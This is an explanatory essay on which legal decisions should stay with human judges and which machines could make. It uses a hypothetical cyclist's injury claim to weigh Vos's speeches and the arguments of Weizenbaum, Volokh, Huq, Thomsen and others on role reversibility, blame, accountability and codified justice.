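# Human judges and machine decision-makers: which legal decisions should stay in human hands

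## What judges decide and how a machine could do it

Judges settle disputes and punish crimes. They hear both sides, work out what happened, apply the law and put their names to the result. Software can now do a good deal of this work. A large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce written answers, can turn the papers in a legal dispute into a reasoned decision within minutes. Societies therefore have to choose which decisions they still want a person to make.

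Sir Geoffrey Vos raised this question on 15 October 2025, at a conference on legal technology. Vos is Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice and second most senior judge in England and Wales; he retires on 31 October 2026, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Master of the Rolls announces forthcoming retirement from the judiciary* (2026). In *What a difference a year makes*, Vos (2025) took it as obvious that AI can write a judgment, and asked what people, as a society, want human judges rather than machines to decide. He said nobody could really tell him why AI should not assess damages in a personal-injury claim, where the textbooks hold numerous earlier awards for comparison. Software would need a couple of minutes, while a claimant may wait about two years for a judge.

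He still gave three reasons to hesitate. One is that judicial decisions are everybody's last resort. Once the appeals have run out, a wrong decision usually stands, and Parliament is unlikely to change the law to undo one mistaken award. Vos (2026) later contrasted this with pensions in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*. If a government uses AI to work out a pension, a pensioner who disputes the figure can still go to court, but there is nowhere to go after the court. This is a good reason for care, but it does not by itself favour people over machines, since a human judge's mistake at that stage is just as final.

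Vos also doubted that machines will ever mimic human emotion, idiosyncrasy, empathy and insight in a completely satisfactory way. Idiosyncrasy is an odd inclusion, because litigants complain about it more often than they ask for it. Later in the same speech, Vos himself joked about the "grumpy old judge" whose quirks only the Court of Appeal can correct.

His remaining reason is that a machine's decision comes from the state of its intelligence at one moment, with no developing human thought behind it. This matters a great deal in common-law countries such as England, where the judgments of higher courts bind later courts, so judges make some of the law. Developers can retrain a model on newer material, but if machines had written most of the newer judgments, the model would be drawing largely on machine-written law. Vos worries that later generations may no longer be able to check what a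 machine proposes.

In the speech, Vos also asked whether offenders should be able to choose between a human judge and a machine before they are sentenced. By February 2026 he had widened the question to civil cases, asking when a person or a business should be able to consent to a judicial decision made by a machine, as New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026) reported.

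### The parts of a judge's work

Judging involves several jobs, and a machine might be good at one and bad at another. In a hypothetical case, a van turns left across a cyclist and breaks her wrist. She sues the driver for compensation, and the driver replies that she was riding at dusk without lights.

The judge first finds the facts, such as whether the lights were on. This means reading the medical records and witness statements, listening to the driver and the cyclist answer questions, and deciding which version is more likely than not to be true. That is the standard in civil cases, whereas a criminal court has to be sure. The judge then applies a rule to the facts. Under the law of negligence, a driver pays for harm he causes by taking less care than a reasonable driver would, so the judge asks whether a reasonable driver would have seen the cyclist.

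Some of the rest is arithmetic. Suppose the cyclist loses £6,000 a year in wages for five years, a total of £30,000, and earlier awards for similar wrist injuries point to £10,000 for the pain. Her damages come to £40,000. But if she rode without lights, part of the blame is hers, and the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945 requires the court to reduce her damages by as much as it thinks "just and equitable". One careful judge might take off 15 per cent and another 25, and both would be acting lawfully. Lawyers call this freedom to choose among several lawful outcomes "discretion". A reduction of 20 per cent would leave her with £32,000.

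Le Club des Juristes, a French legal think tank, recommended that courts consider algorithmic systems for personal-injury compensation. Vos took from its report that the assessment is largely mechanical once a machine has every relevant recent authority. That description fits the £40,000 in the example well enough, the 20 per cent less well, and the argument about the lights hardly at all.

Sentencing is a separate job. If prosecutors think the van driver's conduct was bad enough to be a crime, and a court convicts him, a judge must set the punishment. The judge weighs how badly he drove and how much harm he did, consults any guidelines, and listens to mitigation. Mitigation means facts about the offence or the offender that the defence presents to reduce the sentence, such as that the driver is sorry or is the only carer for a sick child. The judge usually has more discretion here than in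 the cyclist's claim for money, and the offender may go to prison.

Judges also give reasons, so the losing side can learn why it lost and a higher court can check the reasoning for mistakes. Dame Victoria Sharp, another senior English judge, linked this duty to the problem of software whose workings nobody can inspect. In *Speech by the President of the King’s Bench Division* (Sharp, 2025), she warned that "black box" processes could, without proper regulation, undermine the values on which the law's legitimacy rests. Legitimacy here means that a decision ought to be obeyed, whether or not it is correct. The driver owes the cyclist £32,000 even if the judge in the next courtroom would have awarded £30,000. Whether he accepts that he owes it is a separate question, for surveys and experiments rather than legal theory.

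The judge who hears the cyclist's claim sits at first instance, meaning in the court that decides a case first. Either side may then try to appeal, which means asking a higher court to review or redo the decision. Appeal judges in England mostly work from the documents and the first judge's reasons, without hearing the witnesses again, so they are slow to disturb a finding of fact, such as one about the bicycle lights, and quicker to correct a mistake of law.

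### How the software reaches an output

Two kinds of program matter most for these jobs. The first, a risk-assessment tool, is a statistical program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. Its developers begin with records of past defendants, which show their ages, convictions, missed hearings and what they went on to do. They choose a weight for each fact so that the scores fit those known outcomes as closely as possible. In one common form, the program adds the weighted facts into a total, s, and converts it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where e is about 2.718. In a made-up example, s starts at −2 and rises by 0.6 for every hearing a defendant has missed. Somebody who has missed none scores about 12 per cent, and somebody who has missed two scores about 31 per cent. If the tool is accurate, about three in ten people who score 31 per cent will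 miss court. A judge or a legislature still has to decide whether that risk is too high for bail.

A large language model takes in whole documents instead of a short list of facts. During training, developers repeatedly run text through the model, compare the word it predicted with the word that actually came next, and adjust its internal numbers to reduce the error. Further training favours answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. When a judge types in the cyclist's papers and asks for a decision, the model produces a word or part of a word, adds it to the text, and goes on to the next. It does not look up the law unless someone has connected it to a legal database. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) therefore warns that a public chatbot gives the most likely combination of words, which is not necessarily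 the most accurate answer, and that it may make up cases and quotations.

That guidance also told judges that public chatbots did not produce convincing legal analysis. That assessment may already be out of date. Vos (2026), in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, called the quality of what he gets from language models "generally remarkable", though he checks it against documents before he uses it.

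A language model generates its reasons in the same way as it generates its conclusion, so a persuasive paragraph about why the cyclist should lose 20 per cent does not prove that those considerations produced the figure. Human judges' reasons are open to a similar doubt, because judges may reach a view first and find the reasons afterwards.

### Five arrangements for one claim

A court could hand over very little of the cyclist's case to software, all of it, or any amount in between. Five levels of delegation are enough to separate the main disputes.

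In the most modest arrangement, the machine is a research aid. It puts the medical records in date order, summarises the witness statements and finds awards for similar wrist injuries. The judge reads the documents, decides about the lights and arrives at £32,000 unaided. Some judges already work like this. New Law Journal reported that Sir Colin Birss, a senior English judge, uses AI to find inconsistencies within his draft judgments and does not always agree with it.

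With machine advice, the software addresses the question the judge must answer. It processes the same papers and recommends £40,000 less 20 per cent, and the judge may accept, change or ignore the figure. A risk score given to a judge before a bail hearing is also advice. So is the practice Vos described as possible in English courts, in which a judge would enter the facts into several AI tools to see what answer each gives.

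A machine draft that a judge signs is formally still advice, because the judge decides. But the judge now starts from a complete judgment, with a finding about the lights, a paragraph on negligence, the 20 per cent and the reasons for it, and has to find grounds to alter it. Sud.ua's *Суд в США тестирует ИИ для подготовки судебных решений по гражданским делам*, a Russian-language news report, says that the Superior Court in Los Angeles is letting a small group of judges test a tool of this type, called Learned Hand, which summarises filings, organises evidence and drafts rulings in civil cases. Shlomo Klapper, the founder of the company behind it, said that most of the cost lies in verifying the text, not generating it. Outside the courts, the American Arbitration Association announced an "AI arbitrator" in December 2025 for small construction disputes that the parties argue on documents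 alone. The software evaluates the claims and drafts the award, which a human arbitrator reviews.

How far a judge's signature can be trusted depends on how carefully the judge checked the ruling. Vos (2024), in *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?*, pointed out that a machine may write in minutes a judgment that a person would need days or weeks to verify. By August 2026 he was calling the line between machine-assisted and machine-made decisions the hardest problem he sees in this area. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a given ruling was machine-assisted or machine-made. A US federal court has held that a litigant cannot sue a judge who allegedly left an entire ruling to AI (Tom's Hardware, *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*).

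When a machine decides and a human hears any appeal, no judge signs the decision before it takes effect. In the cyclist's case, the two sides upload their papers, and a few minutes later the software orders the driver to pay £32,000. If he insists that her lights were off, he can appeal to a human judge, who will be the first person to consider the case. Vos thought that this right of appeal would probably add to people's confidence in machines for the more mechanical decisions. eBay's dispute system is a rough comparison. According to figures Vos gave in Sydney, it decides 60 million disputes a year and resolves 90 per cent of them without any human intervention, though its rulings do not have the force of a court order.

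The last arrangement is a machine decision with no human appeal, so the £32,000 is final. A second program might recheck the first, but no judge would ever consider whether the lights were on. In April 2026 Vos said that human judges would "surely still be needed" for final appeals about people's basic legal rights. In August he left open whether every case should keep a final appeal to a human judge, as a question for the debate over any new legislation.

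A court could impose any of these arrangements or offer it as an option. Vos would resist machine decisions unless the parties give fully informed consent. Lawyers would call a cyclist's agreement to a machine decision a waiver, because she would knowingly give up her legal right to have a human judge decide her claim.

There are three main positions on how far along this range the courts should go. Some people would keep judging human on principle, however capable machines become. HackerNoon's *Courts Are Drowning in Cases* reported a legal argument for this view from Margaret Satterthwaite, a United Nations Special Rapporteur, who says the right to an independent tribunal requires access to a human judge. Others would let machines decide wherever they decide better. Lord Pannick, a prominent English barrister, came close to this view when he wrote that sentencing by computer would be more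 consistent and would save money on appeals (King, 2017, *Lord Pannick QC suggests criminals should be sentenced by computer*). Vos and others who share his view would divide the cases, giving machines the more mechanical ones and people the ones that depend on human empathy.

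## The case for keeping judgment human whatever machines can do

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made an early and fierce case for human judges in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). John McCarthy, who ran Stanford University's artificial intelligence laboratory, had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and had answered "nothing". Weizenbaum objected to the question as well as the answer, because he thought it was obscene even to ask.

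Weizenbaum accepted that computers can make judicial decisions but said that people ought not to give them such tasks, in a passage that *Judging Computation* reproduces. McCarthy reviewed Weizenbaum's book and took it to say that computers could never reason as powerfully as humans. Weizenbaum (1976) objected in *A Response to John McCarthy* that he saw no way to put a limit on a computer's intelligence. He wrote that its intelligence must always be "alien" to some human affairs, however, because a computer gets its knowledge of the world from different experiences than a person does.

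Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, summarized the book's argument as follows. It is wrong to make others treat people as less than whole persons. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because some human experience cannot be put into words. So it is wrong to give computers work that needs understanding and empathy.

McCarthy attacked the claim about understanding in the *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (McCarthy, 1976), pointing to people who are both deaf and blind and who still come to understand the world much as others do. The example helps him less than he thought, because people who cannot see or hear still have parents, get hungry and fear pain, and computers do not. But it does suggest that a mind can understand much of life that it has never experienced directly. Developers have also trained today's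 large language models on far more descriptions of human life than any program had in 1976, so it would be risky to rest the case for human judges on a permanent limit to what software can understand.

Buchanan, who taught computer science at Stanford, had doubts about the moral premise too. He pointed out that people sometimes want others to treat them as anonymous, as when they vote. Courts deliberately treat people this way to some extent. The judge who puts a value on the cyclist's broken wrist should not care whether she is charming or well connected, and the van driver would have reason to complain if the judge did.

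McCarthy and Weizenbaum also disagreed about psychotherapy, a dispute that bears more closely on courts. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with a computer therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy, a form of brain surgery, also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what the patients lost. He feared that a computer's patients would come to regard themselves as mere objects. McCarthy answered that an operation that destroys essential parts of someone's personality is not a cure.

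If sentencing by machine left offenders feeling like objects, people who favour machine judges could count that as a bad result, along with the machine's wrong answers. Researchers could then measure the harm, and a better machine might not cause it. Anyone who wants human judges *whatever* machines can do therefore has to find something wrong with machine decisions that would remain even if every result were good.

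Senior British judges have spoken against AI judges. Lord Sumption, a former UK Supreme Court judge, wrote in *The Daily Telegraph* in June 2026 that judging is "an inherently human business", according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. He accepted that AI can be invaluable for finding a way through the documents in a complex fraud case. But he argued that judging should remain human because AI cannot empathise with people and their failings, and because a judge's impressions and moral and emotional responses matter as well as logic. He also predicted that people will accept adverse decisions less readily from a machine than from a human being. Legal Cheek's *The hidden cost of AI efficiency* reported that Lord Reed, the President of the Supreme Court, has warned that AI-made decisions could undermine public trust.

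These are serious worries, but they are about what machines lack and how the public will react, and both could change. If a future machine responded to an offender's failings as well as Sumption does, and people trusted it, most of his case would no longer hold. Three other arguments are meant to apply even then.

### A judge who could be in the dock

Two American law professors made the best-known of these arguments. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, proposed that whoever judges should be someone who could also stand in the place of the person judged. They call this role reversibility. The argument runs as follows:

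1. In a democracy people rule themselves, so whoever decides a case should be open to decisions of the same kind.
2. No court can imprison or bankrupt a machine in a way that matters to the machine.
3. Therefore a machine should not decide cases.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Their main example is the jury in a criminal trial. Jurors are ordinary citizens who return to their own lives after the trial, and any of them could be the defendant next year. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson admit that this is not, in any strong sense, why juries first arose, but they count it among the best reasons to keep them. A juror who could be in the dock has cause to think "there but for the grace of god", and the verdict comes from fellow citizens rather than a ruler.

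A professional judge fits this picture less well than a juror. Few High Court judges will fall behind with the rent or steal food from a supermarket. But the same law applies to them, and a judge who did steal would face the same courts. The argument depends on judges being legally subject to judgment, even if they are unlikely to face it.

A more damaging objection is that role reversibility serves ends that a society with AI judges might achieve in some other way. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that democracy requires role reversibility while humans do the judging, but for this reason denies that it must still do so once machines take over. If no court could ever try a judge, for instance, judges might grow careless, or go easy on their own class and hard on everybody else. Making them live under the same law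 helps to prevent that. A machine has no class to protect. If testing can remove its biases and a legislature can keep it under control, the public may get the same protection from judges that are not subject to the law they apply.

In a follow-up article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role reversibility makes mercy easier and that nobody can automate mercy, even in principle. This is a reply of sorts to Ebrahimi Afrouzi, but it concedes part of his argument. If role reversibility matters because it leads to mercy, it is a means to an end, and the question becomes whether a machine could reach the same end.

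They could answer him more directly from the 2019 article, by arguing that equality between citizens is a relation between judge and defendant, not an outcome that a court can produce, like a fair sentence. That relation is missing when a machine judges, however good the sentence. This seems right, but the voters and legislators who adopted the machine would have to live under its decisions too, which is also a kind of self-rule. Role reversibility gives a community a real reason to keep human judges, but the community could reasonably give them up for a machine that convicted far fewer innocent people.

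### Blame needs somebody to do the blaming

*Justice by Algorithm*, a 2023 paper in *Criminal Justice Ethics*, begins with two imaginary judges. Judge Judy considers everything relevant about each offender and chooses the sentence herself. Judge Joe types the details into a program called ProTRACTOR and always imposes the sentence it recommends. ProTRACTOR is exactly as good as Judy at finding the appropriate sentence, so any objection to Joe has to be about something other than accuracy.

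This objection draws on the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, who argued that punishment expresses a community's resentment and disapproval. Feinberg thought this gives a murderer's prison sentence a stigma that a mere penalty, such as a parking fine, lacks. By condemning the crime, the community refuses to go along with it and shows the victim that it takes her rights seriously. The sentence also has to fit the crime, because its length is part of the message. Robert Nozick, another American philosopher, worded the message to the criminal as "this is how wrong what you did was".

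1. A criminal sentence should express the community's blame, and should show how bad the crime was.
2. It can do this only if somebody who may speak for the community is responsible for that sentence.
3. Nobody is responsible, in the relevant way, for a sentence that nobody controls.
4. Therefore people who act for the community must keep control of every sentencing decision.

Joe fails because the sentences are not really his. The author divides responsibility into accountability, which concerns praise and blame, and attributability, which concerns whether a decision reflects a person's own reasoning and values. Joe might well deserve blame if he knowingly picked a bad program. But if ProTRACTOR had a racial bias that nobody could have spotted in advance, and Joe did not share it, the biased sentences would not reflect his values. He could explain why he relies on the program, but not why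 one burglar got four years and another got two.

Critics of Feinberg have long objected that prison is a very harsh way to express disapproval when a public statement would do. The author replies that sentencing adds no hardship of its own, so if something else justifies the prison term, such as preventing crime, the community may as well use the sentencing hearing to condemn the offence. But the critics' point also suggests how a court could use ProTRACTOR and still condemn the crime. The judge could describe it as cruel and cowardly, and leave the program to calculate the sentence.

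The reply follows from Nozick's remark. If the length of a sentence is meant to show the offender how wrong the crime was, then a judge who condemns the crime but takes the length from a program has let the program decide half of the message. This is a bit like signing an apology that somebody else wrote, which may please the recipient only until she finds out. The reply would fail in a country where people saw prison terms only as a way to keep dangerous people off the streets, because the length of a term would not express blame.

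Even if the reply works, the argument does not show that a *judge* must choose the sentence. The author rejects the rule that judges must keep meaningful control, because it is too narrow. A rule that some human must have control is too loose, because it would let programmers at a private company do the condemning when they have no standing to speak for anybody else. The author settles on "meaningful public control", which a judge or anyone else acting on behalf of the political community can exercise. That could include officials at a public agency who design a sentencing program.

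The phrase adapts "meaningful human control", from debates about autonomous weapons. In those debates, a commander's right to veto a weapon's choice of target gives little control if the commander lacks the time or knowledge to use it. A judge's control over a sentence likewise requires the power to decide it and the willingness to use that power.

A public body could write a simple program that would pass this test. The program might add eighteen months to a sentence for carrying a weapon and take off a third for an early guilty plea, and the body could defend each rule as the community's view of the crime. It would be harder for a large language model to pass, because its developers set its internal numbers by training, so no official decided how much a weapon should matter. The author sees the same difficulty with machine learning in general, and thinks that methods for explaining a program's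 output might help. For now, a crude program may pass the test while a more sophisticated one fails, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the sophisticated one for its accuracy.

Under this argument, a private firm could build a sentencing program, but democratic bodies would also have to control what it built, perhaps through a very precise contract. The company behind COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool that courts in several US jurisdictions use, treats how the tool works as a trade secret.

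The philosopher Tommie Shelby has argued that a state complicit in the crimes it punishes may lack the standing to condemn them, and he suspects that this is true of the United States. On that view, little would be lost if an American court used ProTRACTOR. The author replies that human control might at least expose the hypocrisy, whereas an opaque program would help to hide it. That is a sensible reason to keep people in charge, but it shifts the argument from blame to openness.

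### Somebody to answer for the force

Many court orders end in force, whether or not they express blame. If the van driver ignores the order to pay the cyclist £32,000, she can send bailiffs to take his van. A related argument holds that somebody must answer for this:

1. Whoever orders the use of force against a person owes that person an answer, which includes giving reasons and admitting a mistake.
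2. A machine cannot owe anyone an answer.
3. A person who merely chose the machine can answer for that choice, but not for what the machine decided in a particular case.
4. Therefore a person should make each decision that a court will enforce.

Part of this goes back to Weizenbaum, who feared, according to Buchanan's review, that managers and doctors no longer feel responsible for decisions once a complex program has made them. *Justice by Algorithm* supports the premise about choosing a machine, since Joe can defend his use of ProTRACTOR but not the four-year sentence it produced for the burglar. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) would strengthen the premise about machines. He argues that a valid judicial decision has to rest on certain kinds of rationale, and that the output of an AI system does not rest on them. If so, a machine could print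 excellent reasons for taking the driver's money, but its decision would not have rested on those reasons.

Human courts do not meet this standard either. English juries convict people of murder without giving reasons. Judges usually have legal immunity for their rulings, which protected even the American judge who allegedly left one to AI. A government that used machine judges could answer for them by publishing test results and paying compensation, and voters could remove it. If the driver got his £32,000 back with interest, he might not mind the lack of an apology from a particular person.

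The reply is that paying for a mistake is different from answering for a decision. The British political philosopher David Miller uses the term "outcome responsibility" for cases where the gains and losses from an outcome properly fall on a particular agent. *Justice by Algorithm* points out that taxpayers could bear this responsibility for a bad sentence, and so owe compensation, without the sentence being *their* decision. Besides money, the driver may want somebody to consider his argument about the bicycle lights and tell him why it failed. A judge can do this, and so can the judges who hear an appeal from a jury trial, although the jury cannot.

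But this reply shows only that the driver needs a person who understands the decision, can explain it and has the power to change it. It does not show that the person must be involved before the decision takes effect. Buchanan said something similar in 1976. He thought a competent manager could use a program responsibly if she understood the basis for its decisions and was willing to override them, and he wanted researchers to work out how a program could give her enough information to accept responsibility for its output. Nobody has fully solved that problem for large language models. If someone does, the responsibility argument will still be a reason to have a person available in every case, but it will be a weaker reason to have a person decide them all.

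### When the idea of justice changes

In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), the American legal scholars Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman warn that machine courts would change what people value in justice. They contrast equitable justice, in which judges use discretion and moral judgment to fit the decision to the case, with codified justice, in which standard rules give similar people similar results. They predict that machine adjudication will push societies from equitable towards codified justice, and that this shift will make machines look more attractive.

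The cyclist's case shows how this could happen. Judges have discretion over how much to deduct from her damages for riding without lights. A machine that always deducted 20 per cent would be quick, cheap and apparently impartial. After a few years, lawyers would treat 20 per cent as the rule. If a human judge then deducted only 10 per cent, because the street was well lit and the cyclist's lights had failed a minute earlier, people would find her less consistent than the machine and conclude that the machine was better at the job.

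Re and Solow-Niederman argue that using machines to decide cases changes what counts as a right answer. If so, comparing the accuracy of judges and machines is not quite fair. They also fear that machine adjudication would make the law harder to understand and alienate people from it. Paar (2026), a public law researcher at the University of Graz, goes further and argues that AI is structurally incompatible with judicial decision-making. In Paar's view, better software would not fix this, and a society that wanted AI judges would have to rethink the role of the judiciary in a democracy, and therefore the nature of law itself.

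There are two reasons to be cautious about this argument. Codified justice is not always worse, and legislatures were moving towards it long before AI, as the US federal sentencing guidelines show. It can help protect an offender from getting twice the usual sentence because of the judge's mood. The prediction also dates from 2019, when people mostly imagined machine judges as programs that score a fixed list of facts. A large language model can take account of the street lamps and the broken light if somebody mentions them, so it might not push courts towards fixed percentages as hard as an older program would. Re and Solow-Niederman describe a danger that courts could watch for, and perhaps avoid, more than an objection in principle to machine judges.

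### Parking fines, contracts and prison

The condemnation argument applies to the fewest decisions. It applies to criminal punishment but not, by Feinberg's own example, to parking fines. It does not apply to most contract claims either. Suppose a customer refuses to pay a builder £8,000 because the kitchen tiles are the wrong grey. The court has to decide what the contract said about tiles, and it can order the customer to pay without condemning him. But a civil judge who finds that a businessman committed fraud is in effect condemning him, and the finding may hurt him more than a small criminal fine would.

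Brennan-Marquez and Henderson claim only that people should keep "certain spheres" of judgment, and their main example is the criminal trial. Role reversibility could be extended to every kind of case, since nobody can give a machine a parking ticket or sue it over tiles, but the argument is stronger in some cases than in others. The thought "there but for the grace of god" has great force when the defendant may go to prison for ten years, but hardly any when a motorist owes £60. The argument is also weak when two large companies sue each other, because a human judge could no more become a company than a machine could. It still has some weight in a contract claim between two individuals, though perhaps not much for a builder who has waited a year for his £8,000.

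Re and Solow-Niederman expect the largest effects in criminal justice and in appeals, where people tend to value discretion and moral judgment most. Deciding parking fines by machine would remove almost no equitable justice, since the amount is usually fixed in advance. The builder's claim falls somewhere in between, depending on whether the judge has to apply a clear rule about defective tiles or decide what would be reasonable.

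The responsibility argument covers all of these cases, because even an unpaid parking fine can end with bailiffs at the door, but it requires much less when the penalty is small. A person facing ten years in prison can fairly insist that somebody consider his case and answer for the decision before he is locked up, while a motorist with a £60 fine can reasonably expect an official who will read her complaint and has the power to cancel the ticket.

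## The case for machines wherever they decide better

If machines decide better than people, a country that keeps human judges will get more decisions wrong. Suppose that human judges wrongly convict 20 people in every 1,000 trials and that a machine would wrongly convict 5. By keeping human judges, the country sends 15 more innocent people to prison for every 1,000 trials. It would have to tell them that it did so for the sake of role reversibility, or so that somebody could answer for the decision, and most of them would probably still have preferred the machine.

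The five people the machine would wrongly imprison might not be among the twenty the judges would wrongly imprison, so a few people could go to prison because of the switch. But this can also happen when a good judge replaces a bad one, and people don't generally treat this as a reason to keep the bad judge.

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) compares a court to a hospital, where patients care much more about getting the right diagnosis than about who or what makes it. He also proposes a way to test whether a machine is good enough to be a judge.

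### A blind competition

Volokh, an American law professor, calls his proposal the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten ordinary judges write opinions on the same set of cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, then reads the opinions without knowing which ones the program wrote. The program passes if it persuades the panel at least as often as the average judge does. It doesn't have to match the best judge in the country, because most people's cases would never go before that judge.

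The panel judges opinions by whether they persuade, because many legal questions, such as how much to reduce the cyclist's damages, have no known correct answer to check against. A panel member can still report whether an opinion led her to agree with its result, which goes beyond rating its style. Volokh asks how she could keep agreeing with the program and still think it is bad at judging.

This also suggests how to build the machine. The program writes the most persuasive opinion it can for each possible result, then issues the one it estimates is most persuasive. In the cyclist's case it might write separate opinions for deductions of 0, 10, 20 and 30 per cent. Volokh admits that the published reasons may not be what produced the result, but he thinks the same is often true of human judges.

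Questions of fact need a different test because they have correct answers, such as whether the cyclist's lights were on or off. The organisers would use recorded testimony from cases where they know the truth, perhaps because conclusive evidence turned up later. The program would have to be right as often as the human judges.

The program would start by drafting opinions for a human judge. If judges almost never had to correct the drafts, and the program passed the test, the court would let it decide cases unchecked, much as a law firm stops checking a lawyer's work once she becomes a partner. Volokh thinks the main advantage of letting the program decide, rather than just advise, is that it removes the judge's own prejudices, such as a soft spot for a lawyer friend or a wish to please voters. The program might pick up prejudices from old cases, but the court could give it the same case twice,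 changing only the defendant's race, and compare the results. That comparison wouldn't be reliable with a human judge, who would remember the first case. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) reports a lecture in which Volokh said it becomes hard to explain a preference for judges "proven to produce a worse work product".

In 2019 this was a thought experiment, because no program could write a convincing opinion in a difficult case. Courts could now try it.

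The weak point of Volokh's competition is that it rewards programs for persuading retired judges. If the panel tends to make a certain mistake, a program will do well by making it too. Volokh replies that retired judges have spent decades resisting skilled advocates, but those advocates had opponents, whereas nobody argues against the program's opinion before the panel votes. A fairer version would let a lawyer for the losing side attack the opinion first.

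Ebrahimi Afrouzi objects to judging machines by their output at all. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, he argues that even a program that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would rely on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. Volokh answers this kind of objection by comparing two imaginary machines. Judge Hal applies legal rules, while Judge Robby generates millions of opinions and screens them against the precedents. Volokh would choose Robby if its opinions persuaded a panel more often than Hal's.

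That seems right for cases like the ones in the test. But in a strange case that resembles none of them, a program that relies on patterns of syntax may reach a senseless decision. How a program reaches its decisions is evidence about how it will handle cases it hasn't been tested on, so even someone who cares only about results has reason to examine how it does so.

### What a human decider adds

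A defendant might still insist on a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked which of the defendant's interests this would protect. He considered the likely candidates and found none that justified a general right.

Accuracy is the most obvious interest at stake, but the law doesn't promise anyone a correct decision. Criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, which allows some mistakes, so a defendant can ask only for a system that makes acceptably few. For tasks that both people and software can do, such as predicting who will commit a crime on bail, Huq thinks the evidence generally favours the software. If he is right, an interest in accuracy would count against having a human decide.

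Defendants may also want to take part in the hearing, or feel that a human judge shows them more respect. Huq points out that most defendants take part through a lawyer and find the procedure about as baffling as an algorithm. A hearing can also be humiliating, since a powerful stranger goes through the defendant's failings in public and may dislike him. Huq mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot whose users find it easier to talk to because they don't feel judged. This is a fair point about a three-minute bail hearing or a welfare claim, but it fits a criminal trial less well, because the court is supposed to judge the defendant. Huq also says that nobody has a right to mercy, so the possibility of mercy can't support a right to a human judge.

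The most sympathetic case for human review is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious official looked into it. Huq still argues against giving a human reviewer to everyone a machine turns down, because reviewers also overturn correct decisions. The people who ask for a review are those with the money, education or confidence to do so, and they don't always have the best cases.

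Human review of a machine's decisions can add more mistakes than it corrects. Suppose a machine turns down 1,000 applicants and is wrong about 50 of them. Human reviewers correct 30 of those mistakes but also approve 40 people whom the machine was right to refuse, so the number of mistakes rises from 50 to 60.

Huq also gives real examples. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that the federal sentencing guidelines were no longer binding. Differences between judges then grew sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. In other studies, probation officers who overrode risk scores made the predictions less accurate. These findings are good evidence against letting officials adjust a score on a hunch, but weaker evidence against a review in which someone like Taylor produces a document showing that the database has the wrong person.

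The invented figures also give all mistakes equal weight. If wrongly refusing somebody a home is three times as bad as wrongly giving somebody one, the weighted total of mistakes is 150 (50 × 3) for the machine alone and 100 (20 × 3 + 40) for the machine with reviewers, so the reviewers are worth having. Huq rightly warns against ignoring the other kind of mistake, since a wrongly released defendant may commit a violent crime, but somebody still has to choose the weights.

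Huq suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. This requires developers to avoid flawed training data, and the tool to meet the industry's usual performance standards and respect fair procedure, privacy and equality, as well as give accurate risk percentages. People like Taylor would benefit because the agency would have to repair the system for everybody, although Taylor presumably wants housing before the repair is finished.

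Huq would use machines for large numbers of similar predictions, such as those in bail and sentencing, where plenty of past data exists. He excludes decisions with a moral element, which rules out many civil and criminal trials. He also sees a problem with using statistics to establish who did what. If 70 per cent of cyclists at dusk have no lights, a court that relied on this figure would find against a cyclist whether or not she had lights, so its decisions would give her no reason to fit them.

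Language models have since made the moral limit less clear, because they will readily suggest how much the cyclist should lose. But no later event can show whether 20 per cent was "just and equitable", whereas a prediction that a defendant will miss court can be checked on the hearing date.

### A program that passes sentence

In *Iudicium ex Machinae* (2020), Frej Klem Thomsen, a researcher at the Danish Institute for Human Rights, defends using machines for the kind of moral decision that Huq leaves out. Thomsen argues that a properly designed program would come closer to the just sentence than human judges do, and that we have a moral reason to use whatever method comes closest. He concludes that we should use the program unless something else counts against it.

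He would have people write this program by hand from a theory of just sentencing that sets out which facts matter and how much. He would not train it on past sentences, because he thinks courts have long punished too harshly and a program that learned from them would be harsh too. A language model that has read thousands of old sentencing remarks may have the same problem. A judge would still decide whether there was any mitigation and enter the answer. The program would then weigh the factors, which people do badly when there are many, because they fall back on mental shortcuts.

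The design gives Thomsen quick replies to three common complaints:

- On privacy, the program needs no more information about the offender than a judge does.
- On transparency, the government can publish the whole program. If it is too complicated to follow, so is the theory behind it, and a judge who applied that theory would be just as hard to follow.
- On bias, there is no old data to copy. If the theory counts previous convictions, and the police arrest one ethnic group more often, that group will get longer sentences, but a judge applying the same theory would impose them too.

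These replies work better for his program than for a language model, whose developers can't publish its reasoning as a list of rules. The reply on bias is also incomplete. A judge who knows how the police treated a particular neighbourhood can give an old conviction less weight, but a handwritten program can do so only if its programmers anticipated the problem.

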